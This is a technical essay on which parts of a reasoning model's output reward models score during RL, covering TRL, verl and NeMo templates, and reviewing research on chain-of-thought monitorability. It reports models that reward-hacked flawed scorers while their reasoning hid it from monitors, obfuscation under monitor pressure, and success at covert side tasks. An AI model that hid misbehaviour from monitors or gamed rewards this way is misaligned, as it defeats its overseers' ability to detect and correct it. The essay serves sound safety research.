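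Scoring only the answer takes much less compute. With 16 rollouts per question at Qwen3's maximum of 38,912 tokens per reply, a judge that reads whole responses could process more than 620,000 tokens per question. If each answer took 500 tokens, an answer-only judge would process 8,000, plus the question and the instructions. Shorter inputs also leave more room for the judge's own analysis and make truncation less likely to remove the answer.

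Scoring only the final answer also suits most available reward models better, because developers usually train them on the kind of reply a user would read. It also keeps the reward from directly shaping the reasoning, which was DeepSeek-AI's reason for scoring helpfulness on the final summary alone. The model can write out a bad idea or express uncertainty in its reasoning without losing reward for the wording.

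The argument for whole-response scoring is strongest when bad reasoning can produce a good answer. On a yes-or-no question, a model that guesses will be right about half the time, and an answer-only scorer can't distinguish a lucky guess from sound reasoning. A judge that reads the thinking can give a lower score to the guess, or to a correct number reached through two errors that cancel out.

Safety is another reason to score the reasoning. If users can read the thinking, harmful instructions in it can do damage even when the final answer is a refusal, and an answer-only scorer would give that rollout full marks. A team might therefore score harmlessness on the whole response and quality on the answer alone, as DeepSeek-AI did.

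Both arguments assume that the scorer can distinguish good reasoning from reasoning that only looks good. If it can, lower scores for guesses should make the model guess less. Otherwise, the model can gain reward most easily by continuing to guess and writing a convincing justification. The score rises in both cases, so the training curve doesn't show which has happened. Whole-response scoring is safer in domains with checkable steps, such as formal proofs, than on open-ended questions, where a judge can assess little beyond plausibility.

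A team can also have a judge read the thinking without letting its scores affect training. TRL accepts a list of reward functions with a weight for each, and it logs each function's mean and standard deviation separately. A whole-response judge with a weight of 0 adds nothing to the reward, but its scores still appear in the logs. The judge uses extra tokens, but it gives the team a record of faulty or harmful reasoning that the model hasn't been trained to hide from that judge. If the team later raises the weight above 0, the judge is no longer an independent check, because the model will be learning to satisfy it.

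## Conversations with several turns and tool calls

Whole-response scoring is easy to define when a rollout has one block of thinking and one answer. An agent's rollout can have dozens of assistant messages, each with its own thinking, separated by tool results or by new messages from a user. A framework then holds three records of the same rollout, and they can disagree:

- the tokens the model sampled, which the weight update uses
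- the context the model read before each turn
- the text the scorer receives

### Three turns of arithmetic

jybsuper, in *Efficient Forward Pass for Agent RL*, tests training code on a short conversation. (jybsuper is the developer who rewrote verl's tokenization of multi-turn rollouts.) A user asks for 15 + 27, then asks the model to multiply the result by 3, then asks for half of that. The model thinks before each reply and answers 42, 126 and 63.

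Suppose a team trains on this conversation and keeps all the thinking in the model's context. A reward model receives the conversation as separate messages, formatted with Qwen3's original template, which deletes thinking before the last user query.

| Record | Thinking in turn 1 | Thinking in turn 2 | Thinking in turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the weight update | Present | Present | Present |
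| Context when turn 3 begins | Present | Present | Not yet written |
| Reward model's input | Absent | Absent | Present |

Within one rollout, the team is using answer-only scoring for the first two turns and whole-response scoring for the third.

Suppose the model's first thinking passage in one rollout is "42 looks about right, nobody will check", while the other rollouts do the sum. The reward model can't distinguish this rollout from one that does the sum and gives the same replies. If three of four rollouts, including the one that guesses, get a reward of 1 and the fourth gets 0 for a mistake in turn 3, the advantages are +0.5 for each of the three and −1.5 for the fourth (with PyTorch's standard deviation). Training then makes the remark about nobody checking more likely, although the reward model never received it.

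The missing text can also distort the score for turn 3. If the model's last thinking passage refers to a check it did in turn 1, that check is missing from the reward model's input, and the reward model may treat the reference to it as unsupported.

This version of the problem occurs only when user messages appear in the middle of a rollout. TRL's standard loop adds only tool results, so any earlier user turns are part of the prompt, which the update doesn't train on. But QwQ's template keeps only the last message's thinking, so a single user message and a few tool calls are enough to cause the problem.

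### What verl keeps and what its scorers read

By default, verl uses the full response, including the reasoning, for both rollout and training, according to its 2026 documentation and an older edition. The developers chose this to avoid training on reasoning that the model couldn't read during the rollout. They note that long reasoning can overflow the context, and that the model gets used to reading its reasoning from earlier turns, which the shipped chat template removes in production. Teams that want rollouts to match production can set `use_inference_chat_template` to true.

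The 2026 edition still offers this setting. It also explains that verl's agent loops, which alternate between the model and its tools, keep generated tokens unchanged. It is unclear how the setting works with these loops, so a team that turns it on should print the second turn's prompt and check that the first turn's thinking is gone.

The setting controls the context but doesn't change the scorer's input. According to verl's *Agent Loop*, a rollout with tools becomes one list of response tokens that contains the model's tokens and the tool results. A mask marks the model's tokens with 1 and the tool results with 0, which keeps the tool results out of the weight update. The reward code doesn't use this mask. A copy of a verl reward manager on Hugging Face decodes the whole response, so the scoring function receives the thinking and tool results from every turn.

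Rollouts with several turns can break a common filter that keeps only the text after the last closing think tag. The filter works if the model finishes. But if the model runs out of tokens while thinking in turn 3, the last closing tag is the one from turn 2, so the filter returns turn 2's reply, any tool result after it and the unfinished thinking. In a single-turn rollout, the problem would be detectable because there would be no closing tag. Similarly, a scorer that looks for the last boxed answer could find it in a web page that a search tool returned.

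verl's reward models may receive something stranger. As described earlier, verl appears to put the whole decoded response into one assistant message, and Qwen3's template deletes whatever lies between a message's first and last closing tags. If both descriptions hold, a reward model with this template would read the following version of the arithmetic conversation:

1. The user asks for 15 + 27.
2. The assistant thinks about adding 15 and 27.
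3. The assistant answers that half of 126 is 63.

A good reward model would give this a low score, even though all three answers were correct. A reward model built on Llama 3.1 would receive the whole text. Teams that score multi-turn rollouts this way should print one formatted input before training.

### Why trainers keep the exact tokens

The simplest way to write a multi-turn loop is to store the conversation as messages, format it again at every turn, and tokenize the whole text at the end. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) explains that different token sequences can decode to the same text, so tokenizing the text again may produce tokens that the model never sampled. The update would then adjust the probabilities of the wrong tokens.

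jybsuper, in *When Reasoning Models Break Tokenization*, gives an example from a Qwen tool result. Two line breaks in a row become one token when the code tokenizes the text as a whole, but two tokens when it tokenizes the parts separately. A person reading the decoded text would notice nothing.

Hugging Face's solution is to put the sampled token IDs in a buffer and never encode them again. The code still parses the model's text to find tool calls, but doesn't feed the parsed version back to the model. Only the tool result needs formatting. The trainer formats a dummy conversation with and without the tool message, subtracts one from the other, and adds the difference to the buffer. The subtraction works only under this condition:

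    format(user, tool call, tool result)  starts with  format(user, tool call)

A chat template is prefix-preserving if adding a message doesn't change the text of the messages before it. Hugging Face tested the templates of 19 model families by adding a tool message, and only Qwen3's failed. When a tool call has no thinking, Qwen3's template puts an empty think block before the call if it is the last message, but removes the block once the tool result is added.

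The published test uses a tool call without any thinking, so it could miss a template that deletes thinking at the same point. QwQ, which isn't among the 19, may have such a template. In jybsuper's example, adding a user's "Thank you!" removed the thinking from QwQ's previous reply. A team can cover this case by adding a sentence of reasoning to the dummy call.

### How the fix changes the scorer's text

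Hugging Face has published two fixes for Qwen3 that treat old thinking differently. The one-line fix in *Agentic RL* changes only the rule for empty blocks. The training template in TRL also removes the rule about the last user query, according to Hugging Face's list of changes.

| Version of Qwen3's template | Thinking before the last user query | Thinking after it | Tool call without thinking, after the result arrives |
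|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Deleted | Kept | No think block |
| One-line fix | Deleted | Kept | Empty think block |
| TRL's training template | Kept | Kept | Empty think block |

Both fixes make the tool loop work. But in the arithmetic conversation, a scorer's input would contain only the thinking from turn 3 if it used the one-line fix, and all three passages if it used TRL's training template. An engineer debugging token mismatches could choose between the fixes without considering the reward.

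When a GRPO run has tools, TRL automatically switches to the training template for models it recognises. It makes the same changes for Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6, even though their original templates passed Hugging Face's test. As a result, setting `preserve_thinking` to false for Qwen3.6 probably no longer removes old thinking from the policy's context.

In Hugging Face's April 2026 trainer code, the reward model keeps its own template after the switch. If both models are Qwen3 and the prompt contains earlier turns with thinking, the policy's input includes that thinking but the reward model's input doesn't.

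If a team copied the training template into the reward model's tokenizer to make the two match, the reward model would read the old thinking too. It would also read an empty think block, which the policy never wrote, before any tool call made without thinking. In TRL's standard loop, the old thinking is part of a prompt that every rollout in the group shares, so it should have only a limited effect on the advantages. In a custom loop with a simulated user, the old thinking differs between rollouts, so copying the template would put it under direct pressure from the reward.

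verl's developers also considered replacing templates, and jybsuper explains why they gave up. QwQ and Qwen2.5 share a model type, but only QwQ needs the replacement. A hash of the template changes with trivial formatting edits, and users rename their models. Instead, verl formatted each new message after a fixed dummy conversation, so that the deletion rule never applied to earlier replies. TRL accepted the maintenance work and stores reference copies of the original templates to compare against. Teams with an unrecognised template have to patch it themselves, and their patch then determines whether old thinking survives.

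verl's automatic check doesn't settle what the scorer reads. In the older edition, verl compared its tokens with the fully formatted conversation at the end of each rollout and printed a warning if they differed. In the 2026 edition, each worker runs a few fixed conversations before the first rollout and, by default, stops with an error if the text between turns doesn't match the template. A think block deleted from an earlier turn only causes a warning, because verl expects that difference. Both checks concern the tokens used for training. A run can pass without a warning and still send its reward model something else.

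### Which message a TRL reward function reads

When a model uses tools, each completion in TRL is a list of messages that alternates between the assistant and its tools. Suppose the question is 3 times 4. The model calls a multiplication tool, receives 12, and answers 12. Which of these messages affect the reward depends on how the reward function indexes the list.

| What the function uses | What it gets |
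|---|---|
| Content of the first message | The text around the tool call |
| Content of the last message | The answer, plus its thinking if no parser moved it |
| `completion_ids` | All the thinking, the call, the tool result and the answer |

The example format function in Hugging Face's documentation checks the first message for a think block followed by answer tags. If a rollout begins with a tool call, the function returns 0 even if the final answer is correctly formatted. If other rollouts in the group answer directly and pass the check, GRPO reinforces them, and the model learns to avoid the tool. The function works for single-turn rollouts, for which it was probably written.

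Functions that read the last message can score a tool result as if it were the model's answer. If the tool result uses up the remaining token budget, TRL adds no further assistant message, so the tool result is the last message. The sample accuracy function described earlier would find "12" there and give full reward to a model that never answered. Checking that the last message has the assistant role prevents this.

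In one of these cases, training also uses the wrong tokens. When a tool result pushes the rollout past the model's maximum length, the April 2026 code appears to mark the tool's tokens as the model's own. If the advantage is positive, training would then teach the model to write the tool's output itself.

Rewards based on token IDs count tool output too. A length penalty computed from `completion_ids` would lower the reward when a search returned a long page, even if the model's own thinking was short. TRL's logged completion lengths count only the model's tokens, so the usual plots wouldn't show the cause. The repetition penalty also lowers the reward when a model quotes a tool result in its thinking, because the quote counts as repeated text.

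A function that uses the token IDs to remove thinking also has to handle several think blocks. If it cuts at the first closing tag, it keeps everything after the first turn's thinking, including all later thinking. Cutting at the last closing tag leaves only the final reply, provided the model finished its last thinking passage.

### When a trainer splits the conversation

A rollout can't be represented as one continuous sequence if its history changes between turns. A template may delete old thinking, or a coding agent may replace its early work with a short summary when the context fills up. The model then writes its next turn from a context that no longer matches the tokens it sampled earlier, so the trainer has to split the rollout into more than one sequence.

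verl can store such a rollout as several output sequences, although by February 2026 only one of its trainers, `main_ppo_sync`, supported this. The default reward managers score only the last sequence, and so does the code that calls a reward model. verl's explanation is that the default managers are typically for tasks with a single output. A custom manager receives all the sequences and can read them, but the documentation's example of a custom manager also takes only the last one, so a team that copies it keeps the limitation.

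Scoring only the last sequence does little harm for a mathematics problem, because that sequence usually contains the answer. It matters more when a judge scores reasoning or safety. Suppose an agent plans something harmful in the first sequence, summarises its progress, and finishes politely in the second. The judge reads only the second sequence, but if the trainer applies the resulting reward to both, it also reinforces the harmful plan. With an unsplit rollout, the judge would have scored the plan too, so switching to a trainer that splits rollouts could remove most of the thinking from the judge's input.

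The default length penalty changes in the same way. The DAPO manager counts only the last sequence's tokens, so a single sequence of 27,000 tokens would incur a penalty that begins at 20,000, but three sequences of 9,000 would avoid it.

Hugging Face recommends a stricter approach, in which the trainer finds the last point where the history changed, treats everything before it as a prompt, and trains only on the tokens after it. If the scorer also reads only that last part, the trained thinking and the scored thinking match. The harmful plan in the example would then get no direct reinforcement, though training could still change how the model plans, because the weights are shared. The drawback is that a long rollout with regular summaries may leave only a few hundred tokens to train on out of tens of thousands.

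Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example replies, without a scorer. For this kind of training, Fireworks AI creates one training example per user turn when the template removes old thinking. Suppose a conversation has two user messages, and the model answers the first with a single reply and the second with a tool call and then a final reply. The first example trains the model on the first reply and its thinking. The second removes that thinking from the context and trains the model on the tool call and final reply together, including their thinking. The model therefore learns from every thinking passage in the same context it would have in production.

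If an RL team split its rollouts this way and scored each example separately, every thinking passage could reach the scorer once. Scoring only the last example would leave out the first passage. But splitting doesn't always mean that thinking is missing. Fireworks splits GLM 5.1 conversations even when it preserves all the thinking, because the model's template can alter the tags around an earlier message.

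For DPO and ORPO, which train a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, Fireworks formats each response as a single example instead of splitting the conversation. In interleaved mode, the thinking from before the last user query should therefore be missing from training. If a judge read that thinking when choosing the preferred response, training would apply the judge's preference only to the remaining text.

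jybsuper has prototyped a similar solution for RL in verl, which processes each turn separately with old thinking removed from its context and computes the loss only on the new reply. This brings the trained tokens into line with the production context, but it requires the code to process the shared history repeatedly. A cached version avoids most of the repetition, and its most likely next token agreed with that of the slow version 99.1% of the time on the arithmetic conversation. Neither version changes the scorer's input.

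### A recipe whose reward ignores the thinking

NVIDIA's *Two-Stage SWE RL for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking* is a recipe for training a software-engineering agent in NeMo RL. Its server uses a reasoning parser to separate the thinking from each reply, and a custom chat template writes the thinking back into the context at every later turn. The agent software must return the reasoning field to the server, or the template will have no thinking to write.

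The first stage trains the model on single decisions from expert trajectories, and the reward compares the arguments of its tool call with a reference. In the second stage, the agent works on a real code repository for up to 200 turns and earns its reward if the repository's hidden tests pass. Neither reward calculation uses the thinking, so keeping or deleting old thinking affects what the model can use at each turn but not what the reward covers.

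One test result then determines the advantage for every thinking passage in the rollout, possibly 200 of them. The model's solve rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues, rose from 23.6% to 30.4% after the first stage and reached 31.2% at the best checkpoint of the second. NVIDIA doesn't report a run without the old thinking, so these figures don't show how much it helped. NVIDIA evaluated the model with the same custom template, and anyone who serves it with Qwen's own template may give it a different context from the one it trained on.

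A team that added an LLM judge to this recipe would have to decide which thinking the judge reads. The custom template would determine this only if the judge's code used it to format the transcript. A script that collected only the content of each message would give the judge up to 200 actions and replies without the reasoning behind them.

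## What happens to the reasoning when the reward can or cannot see it

In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, which most later studies of reward pressure on reasoning cite. They trained a model with a penalty whenever a monitor found signs of misbehaviour, such as cheating on coding tasks, in its chain of thought. They wanted the penalty to reduce cheating, but the model could also keep cheating without revealing it in its reasoning. Researchers call how well an outside reader can detect misbehaviour from the reasoning its monitorability.

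*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) cites Baker and colleagues and four later papers as evidence that pressure from a monitor can lower monitorability. It is less clear how much pressure this takes. Schulz describes experiments by Emmons and colleagues in which models partly succeeded at getting past a monitor with prompting alone, and fully succeeded after enough RL against it. Schulz considers it an open problem to compare the pressure in such tests with the pressure in an ordinary training run.

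### Two ways to reward a model through a monitor

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) later showed the effect in a small open model in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*. They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on hard mathematics problems, and deliberately wrote scoring code that accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer. The reward also included the verdict of a monitor, which read the reasoning for signs that the model was exploiting this flaw. The model learned to give answers that exploited the flaw after reasoning that looked genuine to the monitor.

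In this setup, the model gets task reward for exploiting the flaw and a penalty from the monitor for revealing it. Yan and Hewitt report that Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) also found that reasoning can become obfuscated when the reward on the reasoning conflicts with the reward on the output.

Anwar and colleagues also tested a reward that uses a monitor differently, giving the model +1 if the monitor's verdict on the reasoning matches the output's true label and −1 if it doesn't. Both rewards use the same text but favour different rollouts.

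| Rollout | Penalty for being flagged | Reward for a correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits the flaw and the reasoning reveals it | Lowers the reward | +1 |
| Exploits the flaw and the reasoning hides it | No effect | −1 |
| Solves the problem with ordinary reasoning | No effect | +1 |

The version that rewards correct verdicts needs a true label for every output, which a team rarely has. Anwar and colleagues therefore propose a reward that needs no labels. It measures how much a rollout's own thinking helps to predict its output, compared with the thinking from the other attempts at the same question:

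    information(i) = log P(output i | question, thinking i)
                     − log [ average over k of P(output i | question, thinking k) ]

Suppose one of the 16 rollouts in a group gives a short answer that the model would produce with probability 0.8 after that rollout's thinking, but 0.1 after the thinking from any of the other 15. The average probability across all 16 passages is about 0.144, so the reward is log(0.8 / 0.144), or about 1.7. If all 16 passages made the answer equally likely, the reward would be 0. Anwar and colleagues divide this reward by the output's length and cap it before adding it to the task reward. When they added it to the mathematics experiment, the model exploited the flaw less and its reasoning became more transparent, even though the monitor's penalty remained in place.

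They also prove a limit on what a monitor can gain from reading the thinking. Let δ be the improvement in an ideal monitor's accuracy when it reads the thinking as well as the prompt, and let I be the mutual information between the thinking and the property it is checking for, given the prompt. Then:

    0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2I)

If the thinking carries 0.02 nats (natural-log units) of information about whether the output cheats, reading it can raise accuracy at detecting cheating by at most √0.04, or 20 percentage points. The label-free reward increases the information the thinking carries about the output in general, which may not include information about cheating. In principle, it could also teach the model to copy its answer into its thinking, though Anwar and colleagues didn't observe this.

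The harm in these experiments therefore comes from how the reward uses the reasoning, and a reward based on the reasoning can also make it more informative. But an experiment that plants a flaw and uses a monitor to look for it applies strong, targeted pressure. Its result is weak evidence of what happens when a judge scores the general quality of the whole response.

### How a reward on the answer reaches the thinking

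Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025) state their main finding in the title *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*. A scorer can make reasoning less informative without ever reading it. The two spillover mechanisms described earlier correspond to two terms in the gradient. Write q for the question, c for the thinking, o for the answer and r(o) for a reward that depends only on the answer. The expected reward then has this gradient:

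    ∇ E[r(o)] = E[ r(o) ∇ log π(c | q) ]  +  E[ r(o) ∇ log π(o | q, c) ]

In the first term, the reward for the answer directly changes the probability of the thinking. This is conditional spillover, and it happens because the model conditions its answer on the preceding thinking.

The strength of conditional spillover depends on how well the thinking predicts the penalised feature of the answer. In an invented example, a scorer gives 0 to any answer that mentions a certain shortcut and 1 to any other. When the thinking discusses the shortcut, the answer mentions it 80% of the time; when it doesn't, 10% of the time. The two kinds of thinking then earn average rewards of 0.2 and 0.9. If they are equally common, GRPO gives them average advantages of about −0.7 and +0.7, so the model learns not to discuss the shortcut in its thinking. If the answers mentioned the shortcut equally often after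 both kinds of thinking, both average advantages would be 0.

Masking all the thinking tokens removes the first term. A more selective method computes separate advantages for correctness and the penalty. It applies the correctness advantage to every token and the penalty's advantage only to answer tokens. This requires custom code in a framework such as verl, which multiplies one advantage per rollout by a mask.

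The second term covers how the model writes answers after a given piece of thinking. It remains when the thinking is masked, and it is the source of parametric spillover because the weights it changes also produce the thinking.

Hadida and colleagues (2026) report that obfuscation learned from output supervision can generalise to tasks the model wasn't trained on.

In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a possible case in a production model. It writes that the model occasionally produces text resembling its extended thinking in turns that users read. Anthropic says that training on those turns may push the model towards thinking that is more user-friendly and therefore reveals less, but it gives no measurement of the effect.

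### Correctness rewards with no penalty

Most open reasoning runs reward correct answers and perhaps a valid format. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tracked two models under such rewards, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They trained versions of each on mathematics, code, science, instruction following or mixtures of these, mostly for 800 steps. To test monitorability, they changed the prompt, usually by inserting a hint, and asked a monitor to tell from the reasoning whether the change had influenced the answer. The score is:

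    g-mean² = (share of true cases flagged) × (share of other cases left unflagged)

A monitor that flags everything scores 0, as does one that flags nothing. One that flags at random half the time scores 0.25.

Monitorability often rose early without being rewarded, then levelled off or fell slightly. Averaged over both models, the score rose by 0.06 to 0.17 by the best checkpoint in the first 300 steps, depending on the training data. From that checkpoint to step 800, the change ranged from a loss of 0.04 to a gain of 0.09. Some of the early gain may come from choosing the highest of several noisy measurements.

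Monitorability depended heavily on the training data. Training Qwen3-4B only on science questions slightly lowered its monitorability on science and lowered it much more on code. Instruction-following data improved monitorability most consistently. Qwen3-4B peaked at 0.633 with a mixture of all the domains, compared with 0.542 for the same mixture without instruction following. Better task performance didn't reliably come with better monitorability, and allowing longer responses during training could reduce the monitorability gains even when performance improved.

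Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, found less encouraging results with other measures. Their main experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 puzzle-like tasks with a reward for the final answer only. One measure, causal importance, cuts the thinking short after each token and checks how likely the model's final answer already is:

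    importance = average over k of JS(p_k, p_T)

Here p_k is the probability of the final answer after the first k thinking tokens, p_T is its probability after all of them, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. If the probability is the same throughout the thinking, the importance is 0, so the model didn't need the thinking to reach that answer. If the probability is 0.1 for the first half of the thinking and 0.9 for the rest, the importance is about 0.18 with natural logarithms.

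The other measure is sufficiency. A separate model gets the thinking with the answer removed and tries to work out the answer, once with the question and once without. The thinking counts as sufficient if the two answers match.

Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Sufficiency fell on 17. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On tasks that ended with low scores on both, training the model to answer directly worked about as well as training it to reason first, so the correctness reward put little pressure on the reasoning to stay informative.

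The two sets of results are easier to reconcile once differences in the starting models and measures are taken into account. Xiong and colleagues started from models that had already learned long reasoning from examples, while Yu and colleagues started from ordinary instruction-tuned models. When Yu and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on a small set of good reasoning traces, both measures improved and kept improving during RL. The measures also differ between the studies. Xiong and colleagues attribute their gains mainly to more predictable responses and more attention to the prompt, rather than to answers that depend more on the thinking. A model can therefore mention a hint more often without relying more on its reasoning.

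Yu and colleagues also added causal importance and sufficiency to the reward. The model reached the same accuracy as with the correctness reward alone, and both measures improved without any example reasoning traces. This is further evidence that a reward can depend on the reasoning without making it less informative. But it works only if the scoring code receives the thinking. If a parser has moved the thinking to a field the code doesn't read, the code would compute the sufficiency reward on an empty string.

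### When the reward favours the wrong behaviour

In the experiments above, the rewards mostly agreed with the task. Yan and Hewitt tested what happens when a reward on the output alone pays for something else. They used gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, with three tasks:

- The prompt set a word limit, and the reward paid for exceeding it.
- The prompt asked the model to compare two responses that people had liked equally, and the reward paid for preferring the one from Google's Gemini.
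- The prompt asked for correct code, and the reward paid for passing some of the tests but not all.

Each case had a control model, trained from the same starting point with a reward that matched the prompt. The models trained on the wrong reward showed the unwanted behaviour in 87% of rollouts on average, compared with 5% for the controls. A monitor reading the reasoning flagged only 18% of the rollouts with the behaviour. When the monitor used the reasoning to identify which reward had trained the model, its average g-mean² was 0.17, below the 0.25 of random flagging, because it rarely flagged anything.

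In most cases, the reasoning was still about the task in the prompt, while the output did what was rewarded. In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to a few uninformative words. Outside those runs, the results mainly show reasoning that never began to reflect what training had taught the model, although the paper's title refers to degraded monitorability. A stronger monitor raised the two monitorability scores by only 0.09 and 0.12 on average. It helped where the reasoning contained evidence that the weaker monitor had missed, but the reasoning in the comparison task contained no such evidence.

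The behaviour didn't depend on a direct conflict between prompt and reward. When Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt but kept rewarding long outputs, the average score for detecting the behaviour barely changed, from 0.21 to 0.19. This matters for open frameworks because some of the scoring faults described earlier also reward the wrong thing. For example, one format check gives less reward to rollouts that begin with a tool call. Those faults are milder than the rewards in this study, and these experiments didn't measure their effect on the reasoning.

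Yan and Hewitt's remedy requires a second training run. A language model receives outputs and rewards from the first run and proposes eight descriptions of what the reward seems to favour. The team keeps the description that most increases an untrained model's reward when added to its prompt. In the second run, half the rollouts for each question have this description in their prompt. The weight update treats all the rollouts as if they came from the prompt without the description, so the model learns to mention the objective without being told about it.

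Using the description in only half the rollouts makes it possible to compare rewards with and without it. If every rollout had it, nearly all the reasoning would mention the objective, and high-reward and low-reward rollouts wouldn't differ in this respect.

The share of misaligned rollouts that the monitor flagged rose from 18% to 85%, and the g-mean² for identifying the reward rose from 0.17 to 0.59. The unwanted behaviour remained common, at 79%. The method makes the reasoning reveal a bad reward but does not fix the reward. It also produced some false alarms, especially in the comparison task, where the monitor flagged correctly trained models whose reasoning described their legitimate reward.

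### Reasoning that moves into the answer

Removing the text between think tags removes the reasoning only if the reasoning stays between them. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, show that a correctness reward alone can make this less likely. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GRPO on mathematics problems. The chat template turned thinking off by putting an empty think block in the prompt, and the reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct.

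The table compares the 8-billion-parameter model's results on 90 problems from the AIME competition before and after training. The last column shows the original model with thinking turned on.

| Measure | Thinking off, before RL | Thinking off, after RL | Original, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.74 |
| Mean length in tokens | 2,700 | 7,200 | 16,000–18,000 |
| Reflection words per response | 1.3 | 13.0 | About 120–130 |

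The ranges in the last column cover all three model sizes. Reflection words are expressions like "wait" and "let me check". The original model, used as a judge, also rated the new responses as more typical of its thinking mode than its old ones in 94% of comparisons.

This could mean that the model had learned a new way to solve problems that only resembled its thinking mode. To test this, Zhu and colleagues identified a small set of directions in the original model's activations that distinguish the two modes. They ran the trained model while resetting its activations along only those directions to the original model's values. Accuracy fell from 0.411 to 0.244, which removed 75% of the gain from training. Resetting the same number of directions chosen for general variation removed 22%, and resetting a random set removed none. Setting the original model's activations along the mode-distinguishing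 directions to the trained model's values gave it half of the gain without any training.

The evidence is strongest for the 8-billion-parameter model, and all of it comes from one model family. The accuracies are also fairly rough, because they come from two samples for each of 90 problems. The untrained model scored 0.17 in one evaluation and 0.189 in another, but the differences between the interventions are much larger than that gap.

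The reward could cause this shift without scoring style, because correct answers followed text that resembled thinking more often than wrong answers did. Among attempts at the same question, correct responses scored 1.6 to 5.9 percentage points higher than wrong ones on the measure of resemblance. One gradient step with the real advantages moved the model towards its thinking mode, while a step with the same advantages shuffled within each group moved it slightly away.

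A scoring pipeline treats this text as part of the answer because it has no opening tag and the only think block is the empty one in the prompt. A parser leaves the text in the content field, so a judge meant to score only answers also reads thousands of tokens of reasoning. Qwen3's chat template wouldn't delete this text from earlier turns either. If a team trained first for correctness with thinking off, then added a quality judge, believing it would see only answers, the judge's scores would directly shape the wording of the reasoning.

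The tags can also reappear when nothing in the prompt calls for them. When Zhu and colleagues tripled the weight changes made by training, the model wrote a closing think tag in 51% of responses, usually about nine-tenths of the way through. If an ordinary training run had the same effect, a filter that cuts at the closing tag would remove the reasoning from some rollouts in a group and leave it in others.

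### Graders that read the reasoning by mistake

The closest evidence on ordinary graders that read reasoning comes from two companies where this happened by accident. Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had passed chains of thought to reward code in about 8% of the RL episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The affected episodes were in graphical interface operation, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering environments. In some cases, preference models, a type of reward model, received the reasoning. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

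Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly changed the model's reasoning, but considers it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets or reason opaquely. Tests on the final model gave mixed evidence. Replacing the model's thinking with a paraphrase didn't reduce its performance on mathematics problems, which suggests that the thinking contained no hidden code. In a test where the model tries to complete a secret side task without being noticed, the success rate with long reasoning was about 3.8%, up from about 0% for earlier models. A more capable model might improve at this anyway, so the rise can't be attributed to the error.

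Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic's controls but notes that the company's risk report doesn't rely much on monitoring the reasoning. The article also warns that later models could inherit obfuscated thinking if their training starts from the affected models' reasoning, and Anthropic does use transcripts from earlier models in this way.

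OpenAI found a similar problem when it checked past training runs with a system that automatically detects training on chains of thought. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, an outside assessment of OpenAI's disclosure, reports that LLM graders had access to the reasoning in part of the RL training for several models, and that the affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

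OpenAI then compared the scores from graders with and without access to the reasoning and found no easily measured difference. Its general monitorability score also stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, but not for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and again found no effect on the score. In separate experiments, it deliberately let graders read the reasoning. All but one of these experiments had more affected samples than any released model, but the experiments didn't substantially change the properties of the reasoning that OpenAI examined.

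The reviewer mostly agrees with OpenAI's conclusion and says that this evidence removed about 80% of the concern he would otherwise have had about deploying the models. The remaining doubt is about rare content. Suppose the model mentioned a harmful goal in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, or 15 in every million trajectories overall, and the grader lowered the score only in those. Training could teach the model to stop mentioning the goal while every average stayed the same. (The review gives the rate as 1.5 in 10,000, which would correspond to 1% of the affected trajectories.)

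Comparing graders couldn't rule this out, because two graders that can't see the reasoning may still disagree if their prompts differ slightly. If they disagree 3% of the time, for example, an effect of the reasoning on 1% of scores would go unnoticed. The amount of training also matters, because if the total is ten trillion tokens, which is a guess, 1% of the affected share would still be 1.5 billion tokens.

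As a more informative measure, the review suggests dividing the average difference between scores with and without the reasoning by the reward's standard deviation. It also assumes that the effect of weak pressure grows in proportion to the number of trajectories. On that assumption, if the thinking's influence on the reward is one ten-thousandth of the reward's total variation, a million trajectories would change the thinking about as much as 100 trajectories in which the thinking determines the whole reward.

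This estimate would be too low for many open GRPO runs. The review bases it on plain policy gradients, where a small difference in reward causes a small update. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can enlarge such differences.

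## How two replications of one recipe come to differ, and how to check

*DeepSeek-R1* is unusually clear about what each scorer is given: only the final summary for helpfulness, and the whole response for harmlessness. A team can copy the model, data and algorithm and still get either part wrong, because neither TRL nor verl offers this rule as a single setting.

### What the recipe asks of a framework

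In the second RL stage, DeepSeek-AI combined five rewards that need different parts of the output.

| Reward | Text it needs | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The final answer | Reasoning |
| Format | The think tags | Reasoning and general |
| Language consistency | The thinking alone | All |
| Helpfulness | The final summary | General, helpfulness dataset |
| Harmlessness | The thinking and the summary | General, safety dataset |

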